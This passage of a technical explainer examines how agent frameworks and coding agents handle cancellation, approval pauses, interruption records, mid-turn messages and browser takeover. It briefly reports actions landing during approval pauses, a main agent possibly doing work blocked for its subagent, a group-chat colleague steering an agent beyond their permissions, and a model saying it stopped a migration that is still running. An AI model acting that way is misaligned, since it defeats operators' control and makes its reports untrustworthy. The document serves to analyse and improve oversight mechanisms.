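| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | No; it refuses the risky setup | No |
| CrewAI | It has no approval step before an action | Yes, on a worker thread | The action lands before CrewAI reports the timeout | Not tested or not applicable |
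| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation failures occur because a framework can stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool itself. If the tool is ordinary blocking code on a worker thread (a separate line of execution within the program), it runs to the end, and its action takes effect after the caller has already seen the cancellation. Tools written as asynchronous Python code, which gives the framework regular chances to interrupt, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan reports a result for them. Asynchronous tools did not stop in LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript. An operator who presses a cancel button cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

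Timeouts varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the action still took effect after it expired. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, then reported a timeout after the work had finished and taken effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow its timeout to be attached to a blocking tool. In Claude Code, a command keeps running after its timeout, and the model receives a notice saying so. That seems better than reporting that the command has ended when it hasn't, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted the command to stop.

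Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, an engine that records each step of a workflow so it can survive a crash. When a run resumed, LangGraph repeated finished actions because it restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, but Temporal did not. Temporal could cancel only tools that regularly reported back to the engine. Other tools completed their actions even after the caller had seen the cancellation.

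#### Actions beside an approval pause

Khan gives most weight to what happens during an approval pause. When a framework runs several branches of a workflow at once and one stops to ask for approval, the others that started with it carry on. If one of them sends an email, the email goes out while the operator is still reading the question, and a rejection comes too late. In Khan's runs, the other branch's action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver the operator's answer, so even an instant rejection would not have stopped it.

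To test the extent of the problem, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and all 577 actions on other branches in the same round as the approval step ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions on other branches in later rounds ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own branch.

Those last 363 affect how to interpret the result. Khan argues that an operator who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait, and in his own test, an action placed behind the approval step did wait. The failure affects actions placed next to the step, and whether those should wait depends on what the operator thinks the pause covers. The frameworks' wording suggests that it covers them too. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing the execution of the graph, which is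 the whole workflow.

Khan's live test connected four real models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times across three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

Khan's 215 runs mostly measure how often these models request the consequential action together with at least one harmless lookup on these three tasks. They don't estimate how often agents ignore a pause in ordinary use. Khan chose the tasks because they tended to trigger the problem, the tools returned canned results, and he built the workflow so that the approval pause was on one branch and the consequential action on another. Every time a model requested the action and a lookup together, the action went ahead during the pause, as Khan acknowledges the earlier tests would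 predict.

On tasks Khan hadn't written, the pattern was much rarer. In a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, he found 71 batches with an action needing approval, and none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such batches. When Khan gave it five jobs that called for two actions, such as deploying code and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. How a model groups its requests appears to depend heavily on the type of task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may group their requests differently.

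Khan collected 13 public bug reports from three projects. They describe repeated actions, runs that continued after cancellation and problems with several approval requests at once, but none describes an action that went ahead while the user was deciding about another. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens. That is possible, but the live test is still the main evidence that it can happen.

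His proposed fix is a separate program called SoundGate. Each tool must send it a request immediately before taking an irreversible action, and SoundGate holds the request until the operator decides. With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. The protection depends on every action going through the gate, which is hard to guarantee for a coding agent that can run any shell command. If SoundGate checked the migration as a single command, the whole script could run after one approval, and stopping it halfway would still depend on killing the process.

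## What the model is told about an interruption

After a developer stops a migration halfway, the agent may try to run it again. Whether it does depends heavily on what the software wrote into the conversation when the migration was stopped. The model has no memory of the stop and works only from the history that the software resends with each message, as OpenAI describes for Codex. The developer may see "interrupted" on the screen, and the client may receive an event with the same word, but neither reaches the model unless the software also adds it to the context.

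### Filling the gap that a cancelled call leaves

When the software cancels a running command, the conversation is left with a tool call that has no output. Model interfaces generally reject such a conversation. Without a result, the conversation also wouldn't show the model whether the call had failed, was still running or had never begun.

The thread *Trying to resume interrupted conversation with Calude code execution block*, on the feedback site of the chat application BoltAI, records one such rejection. A user interrupted a response that was using Anthropic's code-execution tool and then could not resume the conversation, because it contained a tool call "without a corresponding" result and Anthropic's interface rejected it. Daniel Nguyen of the BoltAI team replied that he had fixed the bug in version 2.6.0 and that it was "a pretty common issue". By then the user had deleted the tool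 calls from the conversation and so could no longer reproduce the original failure. A different conversation, which had not been interrupted, still failed.

Deleting the call satisfies the interface, but it also removes the evidence that the model asked for the command. That makes deletion a bad fix when the command may have changed a database. The alternative is a synthetic result, text that the software writes and returns in place of the command's output.

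The interface checks that a result exists but not whether it is accurate, so the agent's developers decide what the model learns. They usually have the information they need, because the software that started the process can record when it started, what the command had printed and whether the process has exited.

When a user or program rejects a command at an approval prompt, the software can record with certainty that the command never started. For example, Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude Code supply a function called `canUseTool`, which allows or rejects a tool call before it runs if no earlier step in the permission process has approved it.

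### The repeated-action bug in Codex

Codex used to leave the model uninformed when the user ended a turn. As Graika, jif-oai and Traut describe in *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, Codex sent the client a `TurnAborted` event but saved nothing about the abort that the model could see. On the next turn, the model could not tell that the earlier work had stopped, so it might resume that work or repeat actions it had already taken, such as opening a pull request.

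In the upgrade example, suppose the developer presses Esc just after the request to open the pull request reaches the server, but before any output comes back. Colleagues already have the notification. The developer then asks for a small change to the changelog. The model's context now contains an unfinished upgrade followed by a new request, so the model could sensibly edit the changelog and then try to open the pull request.

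An older test in the same code checks that an interrupted command leaves entries in the history, including how long the command had been running. So Codex had probably recorded the cancelled call, but not that the user had ended the turn and that the model should not resume it. The model may therefore still have had some information about the interruption.

The fix, change #9043, adds that statement. It dates from roughly mid-January 2026, since OpenAI (2026) dates changes #8963 and #9352 to 9 and 16 January. When a user interrupts a turn, Codex appends a hidden message with a `turn_aborted` marker. The marker contains the turn's identifier, the reason `interrupted`, and guidance not to continue or repeat work from that turn unless the user explicitly asks. The guidance ends with a warning that aborted commands "may have partially executed; verify current state before retrying".

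The marker has the user role, so it appears where the user's words normally would, but Codex groups it with messages that carry settings and does not count it as the start of a user turn. Codex saves the marker to disk before sending the abort event, because some clients re-read the saved log as soon as that event arrives. The marker also survives compaction, in which Codex replaces much of a long conversation with a summary. Otherwise, a long session could lose the warning while the database was still half changed.

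Graika and colleagues also added a test in which a scripted stand-in for the model asks for a 60-second `sleep` command. The test interrupts the command a tenth of a second after it begins, sends a follow-up message, and passes if the next request contains the marker. This confirms that the marker is delivered, but it cannot show how a real model responds, because the stand-in's second reply is empty and fixed in advance. The description of the change nevertheless presents the test as ensuring that later turns don't repeat side effects.

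If the developer types "continue" after the interrupt, that is arguably an explicit request, so the instruction to leave the old work alone no longer applies. The only remaining safeguard against running the migration a second time is the advice to verify the current state.

A post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex “Stop” works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, describes a similar symptom with gpt-5-codex. The user saw the process stop after pressing Esc, but when given new constraints, Codex returned to the old plan, including a step that kept running out of memory. The user suspected that the old run had never ended. The same behaviour could also occur if the history given to the model didn't mention the interruption, and one user's description isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

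In April 2026, OpenAI made the marker optional. It stays on by default, but a team can turn it off by setting `interrupt_message` to false. The client then still receives the abort event, but the model gets no marker. In a newer multi-agent mode, OpenAI stopped writing the marker as a user message, because software-generated text looked as if the user had written it.

### Who stopped the work

The guidance in the marker assumes that the user wanted the work to end, but a turn can stop for other reasons. In June 2026, *Abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026) made Codex abort turns when several threads use up their shared budget of tokens (the units in which models process text). A thread in the middle of a response can finish it before the abort takes effect.

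In that case, nobody has objected to the work, so a record attributing the abort to the user would steer the model away from a task the developer still wants. Change #9043 avoided this by writing the marker only when the abort reason was an interruption.

Under a March 2026 change, *feat: make interrupt state not final for multi-agents*, Codex deliberately doesn't notify a parent agent when someone interrupts its subagent. If the parent is waiting for that subagent, it keeps waiting. The stated reason is that a user who interrupts a subagent doesn't want the parent to restart it immediately. But if the subagent was running the migration, the parent also gets no warning about the database, so the developer has to provide one.

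When safeguards stop a subagent in Claude Code, the main agent might do the blocked work itself. According to Anthropic, since 6 November 2026 the wording given to the main agent has directed it to retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user.

### One message for two situations in Cursor

A synthetic result can satisfy the interface and still omit the most important fact, which is whether the command ever started. In *Interrupted terminal tool result can't distinguish “cancelled at approval prompt” vs “cancelled mid-execution”*, a 2026 post on Cursor's forum, a user of version 3.6.31 on macOS compared two interrupted commands. The user dismissed the first at the approval prompt, so it never ran. The second had approval and was running when the user stopped it. Cursor returned the same message for both, reporting that the user had interrupted the shell command after a certain number of milliseconds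 "before it completed". The message included no exit status and no sign of whether the command had started.

A model that wrongly treats an interrupted command as never having run may post a comment twice, create a duplicate resource or rerun a migration. If it wrongly treats the command as having run, it may skip a step that the task needs.

The elapsed time helps a little. The user gives the example of a command that normally takes about a second but sat for 33 seconds, so it was almost certainly waiting for approval. This reasoning doesn't work for a command that is normally slow. A migration that takes twenty minutes could have spent the first ten either running or waiting for approval.

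In its reply, Cursor confirmed the problem and agreed that the safety implications were real. The company had passed the report to the team responsible for its agent harness, the software around the model. It had no workaround beyond the elapsed-time guess and gave no date for a fix.

The user proposed a field that would show whether the command was awaiting approval, running or complete, or at least whether it had started. The field would distinguish the two cases and should be easy to add, since the software starts the process itself. It would not show how much of the migration had taken effect.

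### Claude Code's interruption notice

The evidence about Claude Code's notice is weaker because it comes from session transcripts, not from a specification by Anthropic. In the transcripts, an interruption appears as a user message that reads "[Request interrupted by user]". A variant, "[Request interrupted by user for tool use]", presumably marks an interruption that stopped a tool call. The wording may differ between versions of Claude Code.

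Either line shows the model that the user stepped in, which is more than Codex recorded before change #9043. Neither includes guidance about repeating work or shows whether a command had started. After a migration call, "for tool use" would leave the model about as unsure as Cursor's message would, unless the synthetic result for the call was more specific.

An interrupted turn can also contain an action that succeeded. PostToolUse hooks are scripts that the user sets to run after tool calls. According to its release notes for 6 November 2026, Anthropic extended them to calls that finish after a new message has interrupted the turn. The scripts get up to ten seconds. A developer could use one to log the outcome of a command whose turn had already ended. The entry does not mention interruption with Esc.

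The model receives a separate notice for background commands. Since 9 November, Claude Code has shown the model only the beginning and end of any command longer than 1,000 characters, both in these notices and in the result of stopping a task. If the migration is a long string of database statements typed into the shell, the notice leaves out the middle, and the model has to look back at its original call to see the full command.

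According to *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026), an article on a third-party site, the version released on 26 August added a hook that runs when the user cancels a top-level turn with Ctrl+C or Esc. Earlier versions had only a Stop hook, which ran when a turn ended normally, so audit scripts missed interrupted turns. A team could use the new hook to save a database's migration status to a file and have the agent read that file before it does anything else.

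### Three records of one stopped migration

Suppose the migration converts prices from dollars to cents by multiplying each one by 100. It works in 80 batches, and the database makes each batch permanent before the next begins. The developer kills the script after ten minutes, when 40 batches are done, and types "continue". The right next step depends on which record the model has.

| Record in the context | What the model can reasonably infer | What it should check first |
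|---|---|---|
| None: the software deleted the call, and the last result is a passing test suite | The migration is the next step and has not begun | Which migrations the database lists as applied |
| Ambiguous: the user interrupted the command after 600 seconds | The script ran for up to ten minutes, or it waited at a prompt and never ran | Whether the script ever started |
| Explicit: the command started, the user stopped it, and its effects are unknown | Some prices may have changed, and the earlier test results may no longer apply | Whether the script or one of its database statements is still running |

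Without a record, the inference is reasonable but wrong. Even a careful agent that checks the list of applied migrations first may miss the problem, because many migration tools list a script only after it finishes. A script that stopped halfway therefore looks the same as one that never ran. If the model then reruns it from the beginning, half of the prices end up a hundred times too high.

Given the ambiguous record, the model should assume the command started. Checking the database and the script's logs takes seconds, but if the script multiplies the prices twice, the developer may need a backup to repair them. If the logs show that the script never started, the model can run it under the usual approval rules.

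The explicit record lets the model skip that question. The model should first check for running processes, because a command can survive a stop. If this one is still converting prices, any count of finished batches will soon be out of date. Next, the model has to find where the script stopped, and the prices alone may not show this. A stored value of 500 could be five dollars already converted to cents or five hundred dollars not yet converted.

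The script's output could show which prices had changed before the stop. If the last line it printed was "batch 40 of 80 complete", the model can check whether batch 41 also went through and then propose continuing from there. A synthetic result should therefore keep whatever the command had printed before the stop. If no output or log survives, the model should report that it can't determine which prices have changed and ask the developer before writing to the database.

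Even if the software recorded nothing, the developer can tell the model in the next message that the migration had been running for about ten minutes when they stopped it.

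## Messages sent while a coding agent is working

A developer who notices a mistake can correct it without ending the agent's turn. In Claude Code, Codex and their competitors, the text box stays open while the agent works, so the developer can type and send a message. When the model receives it depends on the product and version, and sometimes on which key the developer presses to send it.

### Two delivery rules

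A queued message usually waits until the turn ends, while a steering message joins the turn in progress. Suppose an agent is running tests and will then migrate a database and open a pull request. During the tests, the developer types "use the test database for the migration". If sent as a steering message, this reaches the model with the test results, before the migration starts, but if queued, it arrives only after the pull request is open.

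Neither rule stops a command that is already running, because both only deliver text to the model. After reading the message, the model can only respond with text or another tool call, such as one that kills the script.

GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK* warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests aborting the turn for a big change of direction. GitHub gives no measurements for this, but the warning seems plausible, since the model has to reconcile each correction with the original request and any earlier corrections.

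### Enter in Claude Code

In Claude Code, pressing Enter during a turn adds the message to a list in the conversation. The message stays gray until Claude starts responding to it, so a gray correction has not yet taken effect. If tool calls are running, Claude Code passes the message to Claude within the same turn, as soon as they finish. If the turn ends first, Claude Code automatically sends the waiting messages in the order the developer typed them.

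In Claude Code, the developer can run a shell command directly by starting the line with an exclamation mark, and can type slash commands such as `/compact`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code holds shell commands and most slash commands until the turn ends, then runs them one at a time.

This can delay a backup until after a migration. If the developer types `! ./backup.sh` during the tests, the script runs after the turn ends, when the migration has already changed the data. An ordinary message asking Claude to run the backup first would arrive before the migration. Running the script in another terminal window would be even safer.

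A few slash commands bypass the queue. A model change made with `/model` applies from the next request in the same turn, while a speed change made with `/fast` applies from the next turn.

The developer can take back waiting messages by pressing Up from the first line of the input box. Claude Code removes them from the queue and puts their text in the box, where the developer can edit or delete it. Pressing Enter queues the edited text as a single message. Claude Code returns waiting shell commands only when the input box is empty and nothing else is waiting.

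Messages also move with the session when the developer presses the left arrow key to send the session to the background. If the developer takes a message back just as the session moves, the text disappears from the screen unsent, but the developer can recover it from the command history after reopening the session.

### Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code

From version 2.1.275, a developer can press Ctrl+Enter to send waiting messages immediately. In the first versions with this key, it always interrupted the turn. Since version 2.1.281, the effect has depended on what Claude is doing:

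- If Claude is running a shell command, a subagent or other work that can move to the background, Claude Code moves that work there and leaves it running. Claude reads the messages in the same turn.
- If Claude is only writing a response, or is running something that can't move to the background, Claude Code interrupts the turn and sends the messages next.
- If a shell command that the developer typed is ahead of the messages in the queue, Claude Code interrupts the turn in either case.

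In version 2.1.280, pressing Ctrl+Enter during the migration ended the turn and, going by Anthropic's older description of interrupts, probably stopped the script if it was running in the foreground. In version 2.1.281, the same key leaves the script running in the background. This suits a long build, which a developer would rather not lose just to add an instruction. But a developer used to pressing Ctrl+Enter to stop a command and send a correction may now leave a migration running by mistake.

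Some terminals report Ctrl+Enter as plain Enter, so Claude Code queues the draft as usual. Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+S works in any terminal as a substitute for Ctrl+Enter.

### Esc with messages waiting

When the developer presses Esc, Claude Code ends the turn but keeps the waiting messages and sends them right away. Suppose the developer queued only one message, "Also update the changelog", during the tests. When the migration begins, they see that it is using the wrong database and press Esc. Claude Code ends the turn and immediately starts a new one with the changelog request.

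It may look to the developer as though Esc did nothing. The model could also resume the upgrade in the new turn, because asking for something "also" after interrupting the upgrade could suggest that the developer still wants it.

A queued shell command can do more damage. If the developer has queued `! ./deploy.sh` to run after the upgrade, Claude Code holds it until the turn ends, and pressing Esc ends the turn. By Anthropic's description, the script would then run, possibly deploying the new code against a database that is only half migrated. Claude doesn't review commands the developer types this way, and they usually run outside the sandbox that restricts Claude's own commands.

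To avoid this, the developer can press Up to take back the waiting messages and then press Esc, which leaves the text in the input box. If shell commands are also waiting, the developer has to take back the messages, clear the box and press Up again to take back the commands. When time matters, such as when a migration is changing a live database, it is better to press Esc first and stop the new turn when it appears. Pressing Esc twice quickly may open the rewind menu instead.

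### Enter and Tab in Codex

In the Codex terminal, Enter sends a steering message and Tab queues a message. Until February 2026, Enter queued messages by default, and steering was an experimental option. *Make steer stable by default* (Ibrahim, 2026) switched the default on 4 February, and OpenAI announced the change in the release notes for version 0.98.0. A later change, *Remove steer feature flag*, removed the setting that restored the old behaviour.

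Developers can also press Tab to queue slash commands and shell commands for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. According to OpenAI's guide to slash commands, Codex doesn't interpret a queued slash command until it runs. A misspelled one therefore produces no error until the current turn has finished. If the developer queues `/stop` with Tab, the background terminals also keep running until then.

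Pressing Enter sends the message from the input box "immediately", as the release notes say, but the model reads it only at the next model boundary. Some advice to users does not account for this delay. For example, *Codex CLI TUI Shortcuts and Slash Commands* (Vaughan, 2026) says that Enter interrupts the agent's current work, and recommends it for urgent messages such as "stop, don't delete that file".

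Ten days earlier, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* that a steering message does not affect a tool call in progress. The earlier article fits OpenAI's own descriptions better. If the deletion has already started, a developer who follows the later advice will probably lose the file.

Codex handles waiting messages more cautiously than Claude Code after an interrupt. Since a change on 3 March 2026 (Cunningham, *tui*), its terminal has put both steering and queued messages back in the input box when the user interrupts a turn, so the agent doesn't start again until the user sends something. This seems the better default for a stop key, because a user who presses it in a hurry may have forgotten what is in the queue.

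### The turn/steer request and its race condition

Other programs steer Codex through the app server, using the `turn/steer` request. Before February 2026, they had to send `turn/start`, the request that normally begins a new turn, while another turn was running. Lin (2026), in *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*, lists the problems this caused. The client received a new turn identifier, although the events and approval requests still carried the old one. Any settings sent with the message did not apply to the current turn. There was also a race between the client and the server, which could happen like this:

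1. The server finishes the turn and sends a notification.
2. Before the notification reaches the client, the developer types "use the test database" and presses Enter. The client still shows the turn as active, so it sends the message as a correction.
3. The server has no active turn, so it starts a new one with this message.

The client now treats the message as a correction to the upgrade, while the server treats it as a new request. Lin notes that this is particularly likely when the server is on another machine, because the notification takes longer to arrive. The developer may not notice the mistake. If the migration has already run on the live database, the model might respond to "use the test database" by running it again on the test database.

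With `turn/steer`, the server returns an error if no turn is active. As with an interrupt, the client also includes the identifier of the turn it means, so that the correction can't enter a later turn by mistake:

```json
{ "method": "turn/steer", "id": 9, "params": { "threadId": "thr_upgrade", "input": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Use the test database." }], "expectedTurnId": "turn_1" } }
{ "id": 9, "result": { "turnId": "turn_1" } }
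```

The identifier was optional when Lin added the request in February, but by April OpenAI was telling clients to include it. The server's reply confirms only that the server accepted the message for that turn, and the model may not have read it.

If the identifiers don't match, the correction isn't delivered. It would be better for the client to return the text to the input box and show that the turn has ended than to send the text automatically as a new turn, which would bring back the problem that `turn/steer` was meant to solve.

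Some turns don't accept steering. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can use Codex to do its work, and its *Steering queue* documentation lists code reviews and manual compaction as examples. OpenClaw holds a message sent during one of these turns until the turn finishes.

### When steering behaved like queueing

In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes starting a task and sending the steering message "go" five times while Codex was still thinking or responding. Codex finished the turn, then worked through the messages one by one. The user had expected them to enter the current response, but found the delay useful for lining up several stages of work.

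A fault in the terminal version of Codex also delayed some steering messages until the end of the turn, for about a month after Enter became the steering key. Cunningham explains that pressing Enter while the model was generating could add a message to the queued drafts, which Codex sends only after the turn ends. The March 2026 change sends the message into the running turn instead, and displays it as pending until Codex has recorded it in the conversation.

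This may explain the forum post, but the post has no date and concerns the Codex app, while the change corrected how the terminal handled the Enter key. The user might instead have seen normal behaviour. If Codex was writing an answer and had no more tools to call, the turn had no model boundary left, and that alone would delay the messages. However, handling five of them one by one looks more like a queue.

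A developer can use a simple test to distinguish a queued message from a steering message that arrives late. They ask the agent to run five separate commands that each wait ten seconds, and to start each one only after seeing the result of the last. During the second command, they send "skip the rest". If steering works, the model should receive the message before it asks for the third command. If the agent responds to the message only after running all five commands, the message was probably queued.

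Cunningham's change also dealt with steering messages that Codex accepts after the model has made its last request but before the turn has closed. Codex adds these messages to the history as the turn ends. The description of the change doesn't mention another request to the model, so the model may not read them until the next turn. A developer who sees such a message in the conversation could easily assume the model took it into account.

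### Cursor, Copilot CLI, Replit Agent, Kiro and OpenClaw

Other products use the same two rules with different defaults. The table covers documentation from Cursor (November 2026), GitHub (June and July), Replit and Kiro (August), and OpenClaw (undated). Replit Agent builds software inside Replit's online workspace, and Kiro is Amazon's coding agent.

| Product | Default when the user presses Enter | When does the model read the message? | What happens to the running tool call? | Can the user withdraw the message? |
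|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor editor | Queue | After the current task; "Send now" delivers it at the next tool call | It continues | The user can reorder the queue; Cursor doesn't describe deletion |
| Copilot CLI | Steer | During the current task; in GitHub's SDK, before the next model request | In the SDK, it finishes first | Not stated |
| Replit Agent | Steer | During the active turn, at a point Replit doesn't specify | Not stated | Yes, while the message is in the queue |
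| Kiro | Steer | At the next "safe point" in the turn | It continues | Yes, by clearing it in the activity tray |
| OpenClaw | Steer | Before the next model request | It finishes, but later calls in the batch may not start | Yes, until delivery starts |

In Cursor, the effect of pressing Enter depends on the interface. In the editor, it queues the message. On the website, pressing Enter twice steers the agent without interrupting it. In the command-line agent, the first press steers and the second interrupts the turn, so a user who presses Enter twice out of habit from the website will interrupt the turn.

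Cursor has also changed its rules. A reply in *1.4 Queueing Bug*, a forum thread about version 1.4, describes a default that sent messages at the next suitable moment, such as after the agent edited a file. At that time, Cmd+Enter stopped the agent, even mid-task.

By April 2026, pressing Enter in Cursor held the message until the agent's turn ended. *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* (2026) is a bug report from a user of version 3.1.15 who expected the model to receive messages between tool calls. The reply confirmed that the delay was intended and applied to every model, and recommended Cmd+Enter, which by then sent the message immediately for the agent to consider alongside its current work.

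GitHub's descriptions of Copilot CLI conflict on whether users can queue messages. In April 2026, GitHub mentioned queueing instructions to follow the current response. In its June guide, GitHub wrote that there was "no separate instruction queue". In July, its *Command-line commands* reference listed Ctrl+Enter and Ctrl+Q as keys for queueing a message. GitHub may have removed the feature and brought it back, or the June guide may have been wrong. The July reference also lists Esc as the key to "cancel the current operation", which is a better choice than typing another prompt when a migration is running.

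In February 2026, Replit queued any message sent while its agent was working. By August, it steered by default and let users choose queueing instead. OpenClaw may have made a similar change. The documentation for openskynet, which appears to be a fork of OpenClaw, describes an older default that collected messages and sent them together after the run ended.

Steering by default gets corrections to the model sooner, but an afterthought can disturb work that was going well. Queueing avoids this, but a message may have to wait even after the turn ends. Replit, for example, processes its queue automatically only while the user has the project open on a computer or phone.

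Kiro handles Esc much as Claude Code does. If the user presses Esc or Ctrl+C while a steering message is waiting, Kiro cancels the current operation and sends the message as a new prompt. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes this as a way to stop one job and start another. Kiro combines all waiting steering messages in a single slot, so a forgotten message can end up in the same prompt as an urgent correction.

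#### Calls that have not started

OpenClaw differs from the others in how it handles the remaining commands in a batch when a message arrives. Suppose the model requests two commands at once, one to upload the code and one to open the pull request, and the developer types "don't open the pull request" during the upload. In Claude Code, the pull request may open before the model reads the message.

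When OpenClaw runs calls one after another, it checks for a steering message (one the user sends while the agent is working) before every call except the first. If the model issued an upload and then a pull request, and a message arrived during the upload, OpenClaw would let the upload finish, skip the pull request, and give the model a result saying that the second command did not run. This makes steering messages much more useful when the model issues several calls at once.

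However, OpenClaw doesn't make this check before the first call in a batch, so a message that arrives just before the migration starts may not prevent it. It also never skips calls that run in parallel, because it launches them together. When OpenClaw uses Codex to do the work, Codex controls when new messages are read, and OpenClaw adds no check between calls.

OpenClaw also offers a "Send now" link under a waiting message. For tools that support it, clicking the link interrupts the running tool without ending the turn. OpenClaw records that the user interrupted the tool, then delivers the message to the model. For an ordinary shell command on the same machine, OpenClaw cleans up the process before delivering the message. The link isn't available for commands deliberately started in the background.

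By default, if a colleague sends a message in a group chat while OpenClaw is working for the developer, the message can join the developer's turn, which keeps the developer's permissions. OpenClaw acknowledges that the colleague may then influence actions they don't have permission to take. For example, the colleague could persuade the agent to run a different command on a database that only the developer can access, although they can't answer the developer's approval prompts. An administrator can stop colleagues' messages from joining the turn.

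### Typing "stop, don't run the migration"

Suppose the developer sees the migration start on the wrong database and types "stop, don't run the migration" one minute into a twenty-minute run. The agent's next planned steps are to upload the code and open the pull request. The table assumes that the command started in the foreground with the default timeouts.

| What the developer does | When does the model read the message? | What happens to the migration? | Can the message still prevent the pull request? |
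|---|---|---|---|
| Presses Enter in Cursor's editor or Tab in Codex | After the turn ends | It runs to the end | No |
| Presses Enter in Codex or Kiro | When the tool call returns, up to 19 minutes later | It may run to the end | Yes |
| Presses Enter in Claude Code | About a minute later, when the command moves to the background | It keeps running unless the model stops it | Yes |
| Presses Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code, version 2.1.281 or later | Almost at once | It moves to the background and keeps running unless the model stops it | Yes |
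| Clicks "Send now" in OpenClaw | After OpenClaw has interrupted the command | OpenClaw stops it, if the tool allows this | Yes |
| Presses Enter and then Esc in Claude Code | At once, in a new turn | Claude Code stops the foreground command | Yes; the old turn has ended |
| Presses Enter and then interrupts the turn in Codex | When the developer sends the restored message | Codex requests cancellation, but a background terminal survives | The interrupt has already ended the turn |

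The third row depends on Claude Code's two-minute timeout, which returns control to the model while the script is still running. If the model had requested a ten-minute timeout, the message would wait nine minutes. In Codex, a long command may also continue in a background terminal after the tool call returns, and the model could then read the message while the migration is still running.

If the model reads the developer's request to stop while the migration is running, it can try to stop the script, but it still has to decide what the developer wants. It might kill the process, which takes another tool call that may need approval, or let the migration finish because a half-changed database could be worse.

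If the message "Stop, don't run the migration" arrives after the migration has finished, the model can no longer follow it. A careful model would report that the migration has already run and ask what to do. Another model might take the message as a request to undo the migration and run a reverse script, which could delete data added since.

An interrupt works regardless of how the model interprets a message, but it gives the agent no information about the problem, so the developer still needs to send a message afterwards. Writing "I stopped the migration after one minute because it was using the live database. Don't run it again yet" would be much clearer than the original message, since it describes what happened and what the agent should do next.

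According to OpenClaw, a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", even when it reaches the model. The `/stop` command takes a separate path through the software and reports the actual outcome. In any of these products, the model could reply "I've stopped the migration" while the script is still running.

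## Pausing and taking over a browser that the provider hosts

OpenAI's browser agents let the user take over the browser, do a step by hand and then return control to the agent. They offer this because some corrections are easier to make by hand than to explain in a message, and some information, such as a card number, shouldn't go into a message. Takeover works particularly well when the provider hosts the browser, because the provider's software then controls whose clicks reach the page.

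### A browser on OpenAI's machine

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a browser hosted by OpenAI, in January 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how the agent receives screenshots of this remote browser and controls it with mouse and keyboard actions. The agent loop is the same as in a coding agent, except that the software returns a screenshot instead of command output after each action.

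Suppose a user asks Operator to order flowers for delivery on Friday. The agent chooses a bouquet, fills in the address and delivery date, and reaches the payment page. The user can follow this on their own screen, which shows a view of a browser running on OpenAI's machine. If they take over and click "Pay", the click has to reach that machine before the florist's page can respond. The agent's clicks also go through OpenAI's software.

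The software can therefore pass on the user's clicks and hold back the agent's, or the other way round. OpenAI hasn't published how it does this, but such a system can easily enforce a rule of one operator at a time. Enforcing that rule is much harder when an agent works in the user's own browser, where the user can click on the page at any moment.

A separate browser has none of the user's saved passwords or open sessions, so someone has to sign in to the florist's site again. Signing in is one of the main uses of takeover.

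### From the request to the hand-back

Either the user or the agent can start a takeover. Operator's users could take control at any point, and OpenAI trained the model to ask them to do so for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. Operator also handed over control when it got stuck. In ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, the user chose "Take over browser" from a menu, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. The page now opens with a notice that the product is no longer available.

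When the agent asks the user to take over, it waits before taking its next action. In the flower order, it stops at the payment page and asks the user to enter the card details.

If the user takes over in the middle of a step, the model may already have asked for a click, and OpenAI doesn't document whether the software carries out that click or discards it. A click takes a fraction of a second, so it rarely leaves anything running. But if the click was on "Place order", the store may have the order before the user has control. Takeover prevents the agent's later clicks but doesn't undo a form submission that the site has already received.

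During the takeover, the user can type, scroll, follow links and leave the site. OpenAI doesn't describe any limit that keeps the user to the step the agent asked about. Someone who takes over to enter card details can also change the address, add an item or cancel the order.

OpenAI says that when the user returns control, ChatGPT agent "attempts to continue from the prior workflow state". This is much closer to a real pause than typing "continue" to an interrupted coding agent, since the same task goes on. But OpenAI warns that if the agent can't complete the takeover or the return, it may have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again. A user who has already placed the order then has reason to watch closely, because an agent that restarts from an earlier point might go through the checkout again.

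After the takeover, the agent sees the page as the user left it. It still has the conversation and the earlier screenshots, but OpenAI doesn't describe any record of the user's steps. The model has to infer those steps by comparing the last screenshot before the takeover with the first one after it.

Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* describes the opposite approach for an agent that operates a whole desktop. During a takeover, Bytebot's software logs the user's clicks, drags, scrolling, typing and key presses in the same format as the agent's own actions. An agent could use this log to detect that the user had changed the delivery date, which it could not do under OpenAI's design. However, a log of every key press would also contain the card number unless the software filtered it out, whereas OpenAI's design protects that number.

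### Screenshots and privacy during takeover

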